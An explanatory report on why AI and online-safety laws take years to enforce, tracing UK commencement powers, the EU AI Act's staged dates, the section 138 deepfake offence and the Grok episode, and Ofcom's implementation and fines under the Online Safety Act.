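# The gap between passing AI rules and enforcing them

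## What has to happen between the passing of an AI law and its first penalty?

An AI law puts duties on the companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence systems. The European Union and several American states have adopted such laws in the 2020s, and Britain has an online safety law that covers many of the same companies. Before any company pays a fine, somebody has to bring the duties into force, write the detailed rules, set up and staff an enforcer, give it powers, notice a breach, prove it and collect the money. This process can take years, and a failure at one step can hold up everything after it.

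The American jurist Roscoe Pound gave this gap its usual name in a 1910 article, "Law in Books and Law in Action", which contrasted the rules in statutes with what courts and officials do. According to Decoux's *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, Pound blamed closed legal thinking, overly rigid legislation and an administrative machinery that was slow, complicated and expensive. He was thinking mostly of courts bending outdated rules. AI laws are new, so the administrative machinery is the more relevant concern for them.

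### From enactment to a working enforcer

Enactment is the moment a bill becomes law. In Britain, this happens with Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval of a bill that Parliament has passed. In an American state, it usually happens when the governor signs the bill. In the EU, it happens once the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have adopted a text and the EU has published it. A bill that stalls before this point cannot be enforced.

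An enacted provision may not bind anyone yet, because it has no legal force until its start date. British lawyers call the step that sets this date commencement. Erskine May, the standard handbook of parliamentary procedure, lists three possibilities in its entry *Commencement*: a bill can set a fixed period after Royal Assent, leave the date to regulations that a minister makes later, or specify no date, in which case it takes effect at Royal Assent. The government's guide, *Handling a bill in Parliament*, advises departments to allow at least two months after Royal Assent unless they have good reason to go faster.

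The Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms and search engines to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, mixes these methods. Many sections took effect at Royal Assent, on 26 October 2023. The Secretary of State, the minister in charge, sets the start date for the rest by making regulations, and may choose different dates for different purposes. These regulations can be very short. *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Commencement No. 3) Regulations 2024* (2024) have one operative sentence. A junior minister signed them on 10 January 2024, and they brought the Act's new communications offences into force three weeks later.

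If no minister signs, the provision stays on the statute book without effect. The courts can neither bring it into force nor compel a minister to do so, as the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026) points out. In Australia, by contrast, the government usually has six months to proclaim a start date, and if it does nothing the law normally starts automatically, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Commencement provisions* (2025).

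Someone then has to turn the many broad duties in these laws, such as assessing risks and taking proportionate measures, into instructions that a compliance department can follow. Ministers and regulators make secondary rules, which have legal force of their own. A regulator or government may also issue or approve a code of practice, which describes how a company can meet a general duty. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and a product that meets one is presumed to comply with EU law. When these texts are late, some duties cannot start because the statute ties them to the missing text. Others start on time, and companies have to guess how to meet them.

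Even the size of a fine can depend on secondary rules. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. When Ofcom published its *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024), almost fourteen months after Royal Assent, it had not yet made the regulations defining that revenue.

A legislature or government also has to name an enforcement body, fund it and let it hire. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, splits enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. Each state had to designate at least one notifying authority, which appoints the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market. If a state designates nobody, no national official can open a case, and the result may be much the same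 if the office it designates lacks specialists. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the shortage of expertise especially acute for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The naming of a body in law is therefore weak evidence that it can do the job. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records which bodies hold which mandates, but not whether they have the staff, budget or technical skill to use them, and it leaves what it calls the "law-practice gap" to later fieldwork.

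The enforcer's powers may start on a different day from the duties. When the Online Safety Act 2023 received Royal Assent, Ofcom could not yet give a company a provisional notice of contravention, the formal statement that it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. That power began on 10 January 2024. The interval was much longer in the EU. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, applied from 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that day. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its formal powers only on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, so for a year it could not demand documents or impose fines to enforce those duties.

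### From a complaint to a collected fine

Once duties and powers are in place, someone must notice a breach. Ofcom draws on complaints, whistleblowers, press reports, other regulators, Members of Parliament and the companies' own disclosures. If nobody comes forward and the regulator does not look, the breach goes unpunished, however clear the law is. The regulator must then decide whether to act. Ofcom states in its guidance that it cannot pursue every issue. Before opening an investigation, its staff weigh the risk of harm, the strategic value of the case and the resources it would take. They may decide to send a warning letter, accept a company's assurances or do nothing.

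An investigation consists mostly of gathering evidence. Regulators usually do this through requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, and a company that ignores one can face a penalty for that alone. Regulators can also run short of capacity, and Ofcom may close a case without any finding because its staff have more urgent work. Gathering evidence can be the slowest part of the sequence, though the time it takes depends on the case. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation laws around the world, counts almost two years between the opening of the Commission's proceedings against the social network X and the first finding of non-compliance under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

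The decision takes time because the accused company has a right to reply. At Ofcom, the company typically gets at least 20 working days to respond in writing to a provisional notice, and Ofcom aims to hold any oral hearing 10 to 20 working days after that. If new evidence materially changes the case, Ofcom must withdraw the notice and either issue a new one, which the company can again reply to, or close the case. A senior official who took no part in the investigation makes the final decision, and may confirm the breach and impose a penalty, confirm it without a penalty, or drop the case.

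A company that loses can appeal, and a penalty notice under the Online Safety Act 2023 must explain how. The decision stands unless the company appeals. An appeal lengthens the case, and the tribunal may uphold or overturn the penalty.

The last step is to collect the money. Ofcom must allow at least 28 days for payment and can then pursue the fine as a debt, though how it does so depends on whether the company has assets in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). Collection can be very difficult if the company has no UK assets and doesn't want to do business there.

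On Ofcom's ordinary timetable, the reply period, the hearing and the payment period together take roughly ten to twelve weeks, not counting the time the official needs to decide. That is much shorter than the two years in the X case. Fair procedure takes time, but not enough to explain a wait of several years, which is more likely to come from the earlier steps.

### How Britain, the EU and the United States differ

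In Britain, Parliament can pass a law and let ministers choose when it takes effect. There are good reasons for this. The Hansard Society mentions the time needed to prepare systems, make regulations, establish new public bodies and secure funding. But this discretion also allows a minister who has lost interest in a provision to leave it out of force.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to repeat its duties. Its text sets the dates when it takes effect, often with different dates for different parts, and only another EU law can change them. But the EU relies on national governments to appoint and pay many of the enforcers, so a duty can become binding in all 27 countries on the same day when only some of them have an enforcer.

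American states generally write an effective date into the statute or fall back on a default date in state law. They often give enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who already has an office, lawyers and investigative powers, which removes most of the wait for a new regulator. But AI cases then compete for attention with consumer fraud, antitrust and the office's other work, and there may be nobody whose job is to look for breaches. An attorney general also normally has to sue and persuade a court to order the penalty, or settle, whereas Ofcom and the Commission can impose fines themselves, subject to appeal.

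### Four kinds of delay

People use the word "delay" for at least four different things, and they are not equally good evidence that a law is failing.

A planned lead-in is a waiting period that the legislature wrote into the statute. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, for example, took effect a year before the AI Office's powers to enforce them, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Two years is a long time in AI, so the legislature may have chosen badly, but nobody is late during such a wait, and it is not evidence about the enforcer's competence.

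Member states had to designate their AI Act authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 states. The list may be incomplete, because a government can appoint an authority and be slow to notify the Commission. But seven months after the deadline, slow notification is unlikely to explain all 19 missing entries.

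Postponing an AI law's duties by passing a new law is legally quite different from delaying their enforcement, though the two look similar from outside. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that moved the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. A company that does not meet those duties before the new dates is not breaking the law. The legislature changed its mind about the original dates, which bears on how likely the new ones are to last.

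Sometimes an enforcer has powers but doesn't use them. This case is the hardest to interpret, because the enforcer may lack staff or prefer persuasion, or companies may be complying. The AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve, so a few months without formal action after August 2026 would fit any of these explanations. The strength of the powers doesn't show which one is right either. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* scored countries on the formal powers in their misinformation laws and found almost no correlation with government effectiveness (about −0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). This is suggestive at most, since the study has no data on the regulators' own staff or budgets.

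A British provision that no minister has brought into force does not fit neatly into any of these. It has no start date, so nobody has missed a deadline. It is closest to the unused power, but here the minister holds the power and the regulator can do nothing about it.

### Measuring the enforcement lag

Enforcement lag is the time from a law's enactment to the first formal use of an enforcement power, most often a request for information. Informal meetings and warning letters do not count. The time to the first penalty is measured separately and can be much longer.

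In an invented example, a legislature enacts a Model Safety Act on 1 March 2021. Companies must comply from 1 March 2022, and the regulator's powers start on 1 September 2022. The regulator sends its first request for information on 1 December 2022 and imposes its first fine on 1 March 2024. The company appeals and loses, and the regulator receives the money on 1 September 2024.

| Months counted from | to first request for information | to first penalty | to payment |
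|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 21 | 36 | 42 |
| Start of duties | 9 | 24 | 30 |
| Start of powers | 3 | 18 | 24 |

All nine numbers are correct. The regulator's press office would choose three months, and a campaigner would choose three and a half years. Counting from enactment is harsh on the regulator, which could not act for the first eighteen months, but it measures the delay that matters to the people the law should protect. Counting from the start of the regulator's powers is a fairer test of the regulator. The choice of end point matters too. A request for information shows that the regulator is working, but it takes little effort to send. A first penalty shows that the regulator can take a case as far as a fine, though the offence may be no more serious than failing to answer a letter.

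Sometimes the statute itself sets a minimum lag. The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so the lag for those rules could not have been shorter than two years and three weeks. If nobody has yet enforced a law, we know only that its lag is at least as long as the time elapsed so far. Such laws still have to be counted, because an average over only the laws that have produced a case would leave out the worst performers, along with any law that companies obeyed without being forced to. The chance of getting through every step also shrinks as the number of steps grows, a calculation that the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made famous in 1973.

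## Why can an Act of Parliament have no effect after it is passed?

A British law can be passed and still have no effect because its commencement section often leaves the start date to a minister, who may never pick one. These sections usually come near the end of a bill, where members of Parliament pay them little attention.

### How commencement regulations work

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* is a typical case. Most of it concerns data protection, digital identity and public registers, but section 138 makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Under the general rule in section 142, the Act's provisions take effect on "such day as the Secretary of State may by regulations appoint".

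Section 142 also lists exceptions. Some provisions, including those on how long the police can keep biometric data, began at Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Others, such as a power for the Information Commissioner to demand documents, began two months later. One part, on licences for smart meter networks, starts when ministers make a particular set of energy regulations. Section 138 is not among these exceptions, so the general rule applied to it.

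Because that rule uses the word "may", the minister has the power to choose a day but no duty to do so. Section 142 also sets no default date on which any remaining provisions would start automatically.

A minister brings a provision into force by signing a statutory instrument, a piece of secondary legislation that Parliament does not normally vote on. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought section 138 into force.

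Ministers can also change their minds after signing a commencement order. In June 2026 the prisons minister signed an order to bring new prisoner-release rules in the Sentencing Act 2026 into force on 2 September. In July the new Prime Minister said the government would pause them. The Hansard Society expected the government to do this by revoking the order, months after Parliament had debated the rules at length and approved them.

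### What a court will and won't order

The leading case is *R v Secretary of State ex parte FBU* (1995), usually called the Fire Brigades Union case. Five judges heard the appeal in the House of Lords, which was then Britain's highest court as well as the upper chamber of Parliament.

The dispute was about compensation for victims of violent crime. The government had run a scheme without a statute since 1964. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 put the scheme into law, to take effect on a date the Home Secretary would choose, but no Home Secretary chose one. Instead the government introduced a cheaper scheme, based on a tariff of fixed payments, without asking Parliament. The Fire Brigades Union and others asked the courts to declare that the Home Secretary had broken the law both by failing to bring the 1988 provisions into force and by introducing the tariff.

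The judges refused the first declaration and granted the second. Two of the five, Lord Keith and Lord Mustill, dissented from the ruling against the Home Secretary, according to The Independent's *Injury tariff scheme ruled unlawful* (1995). The Court of Appeal had reached the same result for different reasons. As *The Prerogative, Legislative Power, and the Democratic Deficit* explains, most of its judges saw the case as being about the prerogative, the government's power to act without a statute. The majority in the House of Lords concentrated on how the Home Secretary had treated his power to bring the 1988 provisions into force. By setting up a permanent rival scheme, he had in effect decided never to use that power. The government then had to go back to Parliament for a new Act.

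A 2022 case tested how much protection this gives. *The justiciability of legislative commencement decisions* (Lewis, 2022) sets out the two rules that the judge, Mr Justice Bourne, took from the 1995 ruling. If an Act lets a minister decide when a provision comes into force, a court will not order the minister to set a date. But the minister must keep the question under review, or at least return to it from time to time, until the provision is in force or repealed.

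The British Medical Association challenged the Defence Secretary for not bringing into force a section of the Employment Rights Act 1996 that would let members of the armed forces claim for unfair dismissal. The section had gone 26 years without being brought into force. The association lost on every ground. The judge, Bourne, accepted that a court could in principle strike down a decision not to bring a section into force. But he thought the court should review this decision only lightly, because the Act said "may", there could be many practical or political reasons to wait, and the choice was a policy one. He would intervene only if the decision was irrational. He also rejected the complaint that the minister had only partly considered the matter, since the law did not require full consideration.

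A minister can therefore easily avoid bringing an Act into force without breaking the law. The Home Secretary lost in 1995 because he had ruled out doing so, and the Defence Secretary won because he said he was keeping the option open. A department that never announces a final decision is hard to beat in court, however little it intends to act. Even a claimant who won would probably get only an order for the minister to reconsider.

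### Section 138 and the Grok images

Before section 138, English law already made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of an adult without consent, including a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). Making an indecent image of a child was also a crime. But the law did not cover making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it, or asking somebody else to make one. A person commits the offence of requesting a deepfake even if nobody makes the image, according to *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (Davies-Jones, 2026), a letter from the minister who signed the regulations.

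Two weeks after Royal Assent, a parliamentarian asked when the offences would start. The Ministry of Justice replied on 16 July, in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025), that they would take effect "when commenced by regulations in due course". Later that month the government published a four-stage plan for the Act, *Data Use and Access Act 2025* (2025). None of the stages mentioned section 138, which creates the offences, though the plan was explicitly incomplete. By 1 December ministers had made four sets of regulations starting other parts of the Act, including rules for digital identity services.

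That December, users of the social network X began telling Grok, the site's chatbot, to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis. Lawyers Ronson and Grewal (2026) point out that such tools were not new. An app called DeepNude had done the same thing in 2019, and advertising for similar services had grown by more than 2,400% on major platforms by 2023. Grok, however, was built into a site that 19 million people in Britain used, by the government's count.

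On 12 January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the House of Commons about reports of pictures of women tied up, bruised and covered in blood (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*). She said the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child abuse images online, had found "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11. By then X had limited image creation to paying subscribers, which Kendall called "monetising abuse". Ofcom had opened an investigation into X that morning.

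Kendall also told MPs that the 2025 Act had "made it a criminal offence" to create such images or ask for them, and that the offence would be in force that week. On the day she spoke, nobody could be prosecuted for it. Hansard's *Social Media* (2026), part of the official record of Parliament's debates, records a similar slip by her Conservative opposite number, who listed the 2025 Act among the existing laws that covered much of the problem and "should be enforced". If both front benches could lose track of whether an offence was in force, members of the public were unlikely to know.

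Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, signed the regulations on 15 January, and the offences came into force on 6 February, 232 days after Royal Assent. Anyone who used Grok to make a deepfake of an adult before then, without sharing it or threatening to, committed no offence under section 138.

### Did the government need 232 days?

On 5 January, before Kendall's statement, a parliamentarian asked the Ministry of Justice to explain the delay. The ministry replied on 19 January, four days after the signing. Its reply, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), says that ministers start many criminal provisions by regulation so that there is time to "manage impacts on the criminal justice system and operational preparedness". It also describes a 21-day gap between signature and commencement as standard practice for new offences.

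The standard gap accounts for the last three weeks, but not for the 210 days before the signature. For those days, the ministry's reply contains only the general reason. Prosecutors do need guidance on new offences, police forces need to train officers, and courts have to plan for the cases. But the ministry did not name any task that was still unfinished in, say, October.

In the House of Lords on 14 January, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked why ministers, who "had the power for months", had needed a crisis to act (Hansard, 2026). Ronson and Grewal find "no meaningful justification" for the delay and think the most likely cause was political hesitation, because the government wanted Britain to look friendly to AI companies.

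The dates mostly support the critics. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt presses Ofcom on X’s Grok* that on 9 January the government was promising to criminalise the creation of these images "in the coming weeks". The minister signed six days later. The Justice Secretary, David Lammy, said the government had fast-tracked the work, according to LBC's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash*. Going ahead would have been reckless if the police and courts had needed more months to prepare. More likely, the preparation was nearly complete or had never been a serious obstacle.

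The new communications offences in the Online Safety Act 2023 are a rough comparison. The same police forces and courts had to absorb them, and they came into force 97 days after Royal Assent. Section 138 took 232 days, more than twice as long. This is only one comparison, under a different government, but it suggests that 232 days was slow even by the standards of the criminal justice system.

Ronson and Grewal's explanation is less convincing than their complaint. Section 138 punishes the people who make or request images and puts no new duty on AI developers, so a government keen to please developers had little reason to hold it back. They also offer no direct evidence of that motive. A simpler explanation is that the offence was a low priority for a busy department until the Grok images made it a top one. Davies-Jones's letter fits this explanation, since its case for the offences begins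 with the "intense public concern in recent weeks".

Whether a provision takes effect may also depend on where it came from. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, said that the new offences came out of amendments made in the House of Lords. In a 2013 debate, Baroness Royall repeated a story about a member of the Commons who had dismissed another Lords amendment because "they won't implement it anyway" (Hansard, 2013). The story is hearsay, and in the case of the new offences, ministers had said in July that they were committed to the offence. But a government does have an incentive to accept an amendment to get its bill through and then not bring the provision into force.

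### Self-driving cars: a delay with a timetable

The best argument for ministerial discretion is that some laws cannot work on the day Parliament passes them. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, for example, received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but its central part, the system for authorising self-driving vehicles, was still not in force in June 2026.

Much of the wait comes from the Act itself, which prevents the Secretary of State from authorising any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect. Ministers have to draft this statement, consult manufacturers, road users and road safety groups, and then win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. If the authorisation system had started first, companies could have applied for approval before the principles for judging their vehicles were written. The official *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* lists many other tasks,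 such as creating an independent team to investigate accidents and working out how vehicles should withstand cyber-attacks.

Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* (2026) and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) give the dates of the steps so far. The Department for Transport (2025) gives the target for the full system.

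| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Royal Assent |
| 1 January 2026 | Offences of tampering with vehicles extended to self-driving equipment and software |
| 15 May 2026 | Permit scheme for self-driving taxi and bus services begins |
| 17 June to 9 September 2026 | Consultation on the draft safety principles |
| 7 January 2027 | Only approved vehicles may be marketed as "self-driving", "driverless" and the like |
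| Second half of 2027 | Full system due to start |

If the government keeps to this timetable, the full system will start more than three years after Royal Assent. That is roughly five times as long as section 138 took, but it is easier to defend because the government has published what it needs to do and when it expects to finish, so outsiders can tell whether it is late. There has already been some slippage. When the Act passed, ministers hoped to have cars without human safety drivers on the roads as soon as 2026, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* (2025). A pilot scheme that opened for applications in May 2026 may still achieve part of that goal.

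The companies covered by this Act also want it to start, since it opens a market to them. There is pressure for speed within government too, where the Department for Transport has forecast 38,000 jobs and £42 billion for the economy by 2035. Determined campaigners supported Section 138, but no industry was waiting for it to start.

### Age checks: a law that ministers dropped

Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 would have required commercial pornography sites to check that their users were adults, with penalties for sites that hosted "extreme" material. Ministers never brought it fully into force. After repeated delays, they abandoned it in October 2019 without a vote in Parliament.

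Ministers planned to deal with the problem in a wider law on online safety. This was a reasonable argument, because children also find pornography on social media, which a law about commercial pornography sites would not cover. But the wider law did not exist yet, and the AVPA, a trade body for companies that sell age checks, warned that it would be years before anyone enforced a replacement. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, four years after ministers dropped the earlier scheme, and neither law required the checks in the meantime.

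People affected by the decision went to court. CARE, a Christian charity that had campaigned for the checks, reported in *Legal challenge alleging govt failed kids by refusing to enforce porn safeguards* (2021) that the High Court gave them permission for a judicial review in November 2021. Permission means only that a judge found the case arguable. The Fire Brigades Union ruling gave the claimants an argument, because ministers had openly given up on a provision that was still on the statute book, but it would not have let them obtain an order to start the age checks.

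### How much British law is not in force?

The UK government keeps no running count of provisions waiting to come into force. When asked which provisions passed since May 2010 were still waiting, the Cabinet Office replied that it has no central database and pointed to the public legislation website, where a reader can check one Act at a time. New Zealand's drafting office, by contrast, publishes a table of legislation waiting for a start date, which covered 23 Acts in October 2017, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Legislation waits to be brought into force* (2017).

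The British figures that do exist come from occasional answers and one-off exercises, and they seem to disagree wildly.

- In 1994 the Lord Chancellor thought that about 1% of the relevant provisions in Acts from 1989 to 1992 were not in force (Hansard (1994)).
- A written answer a year later put the number of Acts not fully in force at about 100 out of 3,300, or 3%, among those passed before the end of 1990 and still on the statute book (Hansard).
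- An official list from 1997 had 69 of the 810 Acts passed between May 1979 and December 1992, or 8.5% (Hansard (1997)).
- In 2013 the Conservative peer Lord Norton, working from an earlier government answer, counted 147 Acts passed since 1997 with at least one section or schedule that ministers had never started.
- The House of Lords Library estimated in 2022 that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 had at least one provision never brought fully into force.

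Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates count Acts and others count provisions. An Act with 200 sections counts as "not fully in force" if a single section is not yet in force, so 1% of provisions and 8.5% of Acts can both be right. Counts that include recent Acts also include provisions that will come into force in due course. Lord Gardiner, the government's spokesman in the 2013 debate, said that only a very small proportion of legislation was still not in force after two or three years, which is consistent with the 1% figure.

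The average risk that a provision will not come into force is therefore small, but that average covers thousands of routine sections and is a poor guide to the contested ones. The Care Act 2014 included a cap on what people pay for social care, which is still not in force after more than a decade. These totals also miss laws that come into force late. A count of provisions not yet in force would have included section 138 in January 2026 but not in March.

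### Would a deadline help?

In 2000 a Conservative Party commission chaired by Lord Norton proposed that any provision still not in force five years after Royal Assent should lapse. This would tidy the statute book, and Norton hoped it would also focus ministers' attention. Lord Gardiner objected that a fixed period was arbitrary and that useful law could be lost because the details were not ready in time. A worse problem is that a minister who disliked a provision could get rid of it just by waiting five years.

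In Australia, a law normally starts automatically if the government has not acted within six months, so inaction does not block it indefinitely. Under this rule, section 138 would have come into force around 20 December 2025, while the Grok trend was spreading and about seven weeks before it actually did.

An automatic start can also go wrong. The Football Spectators Act 1989 would have made every football fan carry a membership card, but Lord Taylor's report on the Hillsborough stadium disaster then concluded that a card scheme was a bad idea. Lord McIntosh, a Labour minister, used this example in 1997 to argue against fixed dates, saying it was lucky that the scheme had not begun before the report came out. His point is fair, but a government with new evidence against a law can ask Parliament to postpone or repeal it, and then has to defend the change in public. For complicated schemes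 such as the one for self-driving cars, Parliament could set a longer period before the law starts.

Lord Norton has more recently suggested a milder reform: that ministers report regularly on provisions they have not brought into force and explain any long delay. The government told the Lords in 2013 that it already did something like this by reviewing each Act three to five years after enactment. On that schedule, ministers would not have had to account for section 138 before June 2028.

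## How long did Britain's Online Safety Act take to reach platforms?

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Its first large set of duties, on illegal content, reached platforms almost seventeen months later, and the first fine came seven months after that. Some of the duties meant for the largest platforms still had no effect in December 2026. Most of the delay came from writing codes of practice, because the Act ties the start of its main duties to them. Ministers' reluctance to sign commencement orders explains little of it.

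| Date | Step | Days since Royal Assent |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Royal Assent | 0 |
| 9 November 2023 | Ofcom opens its consultation on illegal content | 14 |
| 8 May 2024 | Ofcom opens its consultation on protecting children | 195 |
| 16 December 2024 | Illegal-content codes go before Parliament | 417 |
| 17 January 2025 | Duties begin for sites that publish their own pornography | 449 |
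| 17 March 2025 | Illegal-content duties begin | 508 |
| 24 April 2025 | Children's codes go before Parliament | 546 |
| 25 July 2025 | Child-safety duties begin | 638 |
| 13 October 2025 | First fine | 718 |
| 10 July 2026 | Ofcom publishes the register of categorised services | 988 |
| Mid-2027 | Last major codes due | about 1,340 |

The House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation, about three years and eight months after Royal Assent.

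Ofcom acted quickly once it could. On 9 April 2025 it opened its first investigation under the Act, into an online suicide forum that had given a limited answer to a formal request for information. The enforcement lag was therefore at most 531 days, only 23 of them after the illegal-content duties began.

### Why most duties needed a code first

The Act's duty to take "proportionate" measures against illegal content is vague, but a company that adopts the measures in a code of practice counts as complying with the duty. Parliament didn't want companies to face large fines for misreading the wording, so it made each safety duty start on the day the first code covering it came into force.

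Ofcom drafts each code, consults on it and sends it to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament but can first order changes on limited grounds. Either House then has 40 days, not counting long recesses, to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code and it comes into force 21 days later.

Ofcom had drafts of the illegal-content codes ready two weeks after Royal Assent. The consultation stayed open for 106 days, and Ofcom then spent 297 days going through the responses and finishing the codes. The parliamentary stage, including the 21-day wait, took 91 days. Consultation and drafting therefore took about four-fifths of the 508 days. The children's codes spent almost as long in the parliamentary stage, 92 days, but Ofcom started consulting on them six months later than on the illegal-content codes.

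Parliament had given Ofcom 18 months from Royal Assent to finish both sets of codes. Ofcom delivered the first in under 14 months and the second about a day before the deadline. The wait up to July 2025 was therefore mostly planned, and any criticism of its length applies to Parliament as much as to Ofcom.

Changes to the rules go through much of the same process. When two offences became "priority" offences, which platforms must act against proactively, Ofcom had to propose changes to six sets of documents. It closed its consultation on those changes in April 2026 and confirmed its decisions in June. Ofcom began consulting on another package of safety measures in June 2025, with decisions due by autumn 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

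On 9 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place the new measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Eight months earlier, users of X had flooded the site with such pictures in the Grok episode. Stronger measures against child sexual abuse material followed in November, in Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

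### The register and the Wikipedia case

The longest delay affects the extra duties for the biggest services. These include giving adults more control over what they see, letting users verify their identity, tackling fraudulent advertising and publishing transparency reports. The duties apply only to "categorised" services, so no service had to comply until Ofcom had published a register of them.

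Ofcom could not start with the register, because ministers had to set the thresholds first. It published its advice on them in March 2024. The government's regulations came into force in February 2025, eleven months later, with a general election in between. They put a service in Category 1, the most demanding group, if it meets either of two tests:

- It has more than 34 million monthly users in Britain and uses a recommender system, which selects content for each user.
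- It has more than 7 million monthly users in Britain, uses a recommender system and lets users forward or share other people's posts.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in the High Court in 2025. It feared that Category 1 status would require it to offer identity checks to its volunteer editors, many of whom write under pseudonyms, and would let verified users block contributions from unverified ones. Editors in some countries risk prison if their identities become known. The foundation argued that ministers had designed the thresholds for social media and unintentionally included Wikipedia.

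Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the case in August 2025. But he warned that his ruling did not authorise rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia, and he left the foundation free to bring another challenge if Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1.

Ofcom took the warning seriously. It had planned to publish the register in summer 2025, but its November *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) moved the date to summer 2026 and added a stage in which companies could dispute their provisional category. The same day, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, expressed her "deep disappointment" in a letter published as DSIT's *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act* (2025). She worried that women and girls, and users facing antisemitic abuse, would wait longer for protection. An Ofcom spokesperson said the cause of the delay was beyond the regulator's control, according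 to WMBD Radio.

That defence is only partly convincing. The litigation lasted from May to August, and the register came out eleven months after the judgment. Companies did not receive their provisional decisions until March 2026. Part of the year's delay therefore came from Ofcom's choice to respond cautiously to a case the government had won. But the judge had all but invited a second claim, and having a court strike down the register would have delayed the process more than the extra stage did.

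Ofcom finally published its *Register of categorised services* on 10 July 2026. It lists eleven services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, X, YouTube, WhatsApp and Roblox. Ofcom put Wikipedia on a separate list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which have at least three-quarters of the required users but no additional duties. The Wikimedia Foundation lost in court but, for now, has most of what it wanted. Ofcom has to keep the register up to date, so Wikipedia could still move into Category 1.

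Even the companies on the register do not yet owe most of the additional duties. Some, such as those on freedom of expression and privacy, began on the day of publication. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *OSA categorisation* that many of the most significant duties, including those on user empowerment and fraudulent advertising, must wait for further codes. Ofcom's consultations on these codes closed on 2 October 2026, and it has promised final versions by mid-2027 at the latest. The first two sets of codes came into force three months after reaching that stage. If Ofcom publishes the final versions in mid-2027 and they take as long to come into force, some duties may not start until autumn 2027, four years after Royal Assent.

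### Whom Ofcom has investigated and fined

Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies under the Act. In the year to March 2026, it kept £88.7 million of its radio spectrum fees, up from £78.0 million the year before, to pay for online safety and its older work on video-sharing platforms, according to its *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026). The £88.7 million is nearly two-fifths of Ofcom's budget and less than £900 for each company it regulates.

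Ofcom had the equivalent of 1,682 full-time staff that year, including those who deal with broadband, broadcasting and the post. Even if all of them worked on online safety, each would have about 60 companies to cover. The industry starts paying for the regime only in 2026/27. Ofcom expected to charge liable companies roughly 0.02% to 0.03% of their revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*.

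Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services in its first year of enforcement. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) reports 18 fines in one place and 16 fines against six services in another. The lower figure matches a count Ofcom gave in March 2026, when the fines totalled nearly £4 million.

More than 80 of the services under investigation were pornography sites. Ofcom had opened an enforcement programme for this sector in January 2025. Starting there made sense because children's exposure to pornography was one of Parliament's main concerns, and an investigator can check whether a site asks for proof of age by visiting it. It is much harder to prove that a huge social network's systems for removing illegal content are inadequate.

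Ofcom issued the first fine four months after opening the case, charging 4chan, an anonymous American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. Cases about age checks take longer. Ofcom opened its investigation of the pornography site Fapello on 19 November 2025 and fined the provider £630,000 on 9 July 2026, 232 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined Fapello's provider GBP 630,000*.

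Ofcom's fines have grown but are still far below the maximum. In February 2026 it fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, by the legal scholar Antoniou (2026), calls this fine a record, but it was less than a twelfth of the £18 million that Ofcom can fine even the smallest company.

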